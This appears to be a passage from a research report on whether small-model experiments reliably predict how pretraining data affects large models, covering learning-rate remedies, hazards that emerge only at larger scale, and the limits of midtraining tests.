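Here a measures how quickly the test loss starts to fall along the step's direction, and b measures how sharply the loss curves along it. Suppose one dataset has a = 3 and b = 8, and another has a = 2 and b = 1. With a step size of η = 0.1, the first dataset lowers the loss by 0.26 and the second by 0.195, so the first looks better. With η = 0.5, the first lowers it by 0.5 and the second by 0.875, so the second looks better.

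Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. This raised the correlation between the small models' rankings and the larger model's from below 0.75 to above 0.92. However, the largest models had only a billion parameters, and the researchers measured only prediction loss and benchmark accuracy. The remedy may not work for behaviour, because a small model that has learned very slowly may write text too incoherent for a toxicity score to mean much. Nobody has checked whether such a model's ranking predicts behaviour after post-training.

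Tests on small models can also miss a hazard completely. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the share of biographies learned from a given mix jumped from almost none to most once models passed a certain size. The rarer the biographies were, the larger a model had to be to learn them. If the same holds for virology papers, a developer could test a collection on a small model, see no change on the hazard exam, and then train a large model that learns the material. Testing at several sizes would help, but the jump might still occur at a size larger than any tested.

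A midtraining test has a different limitation, because it measures only the effect of adding text late in training. The experiments with stories of misbehaving AI and with medical filtering both showed that timing can change the result. A developer deciding what to include from the start of pretraining therefore needs at least some runs that test the choice from the start.
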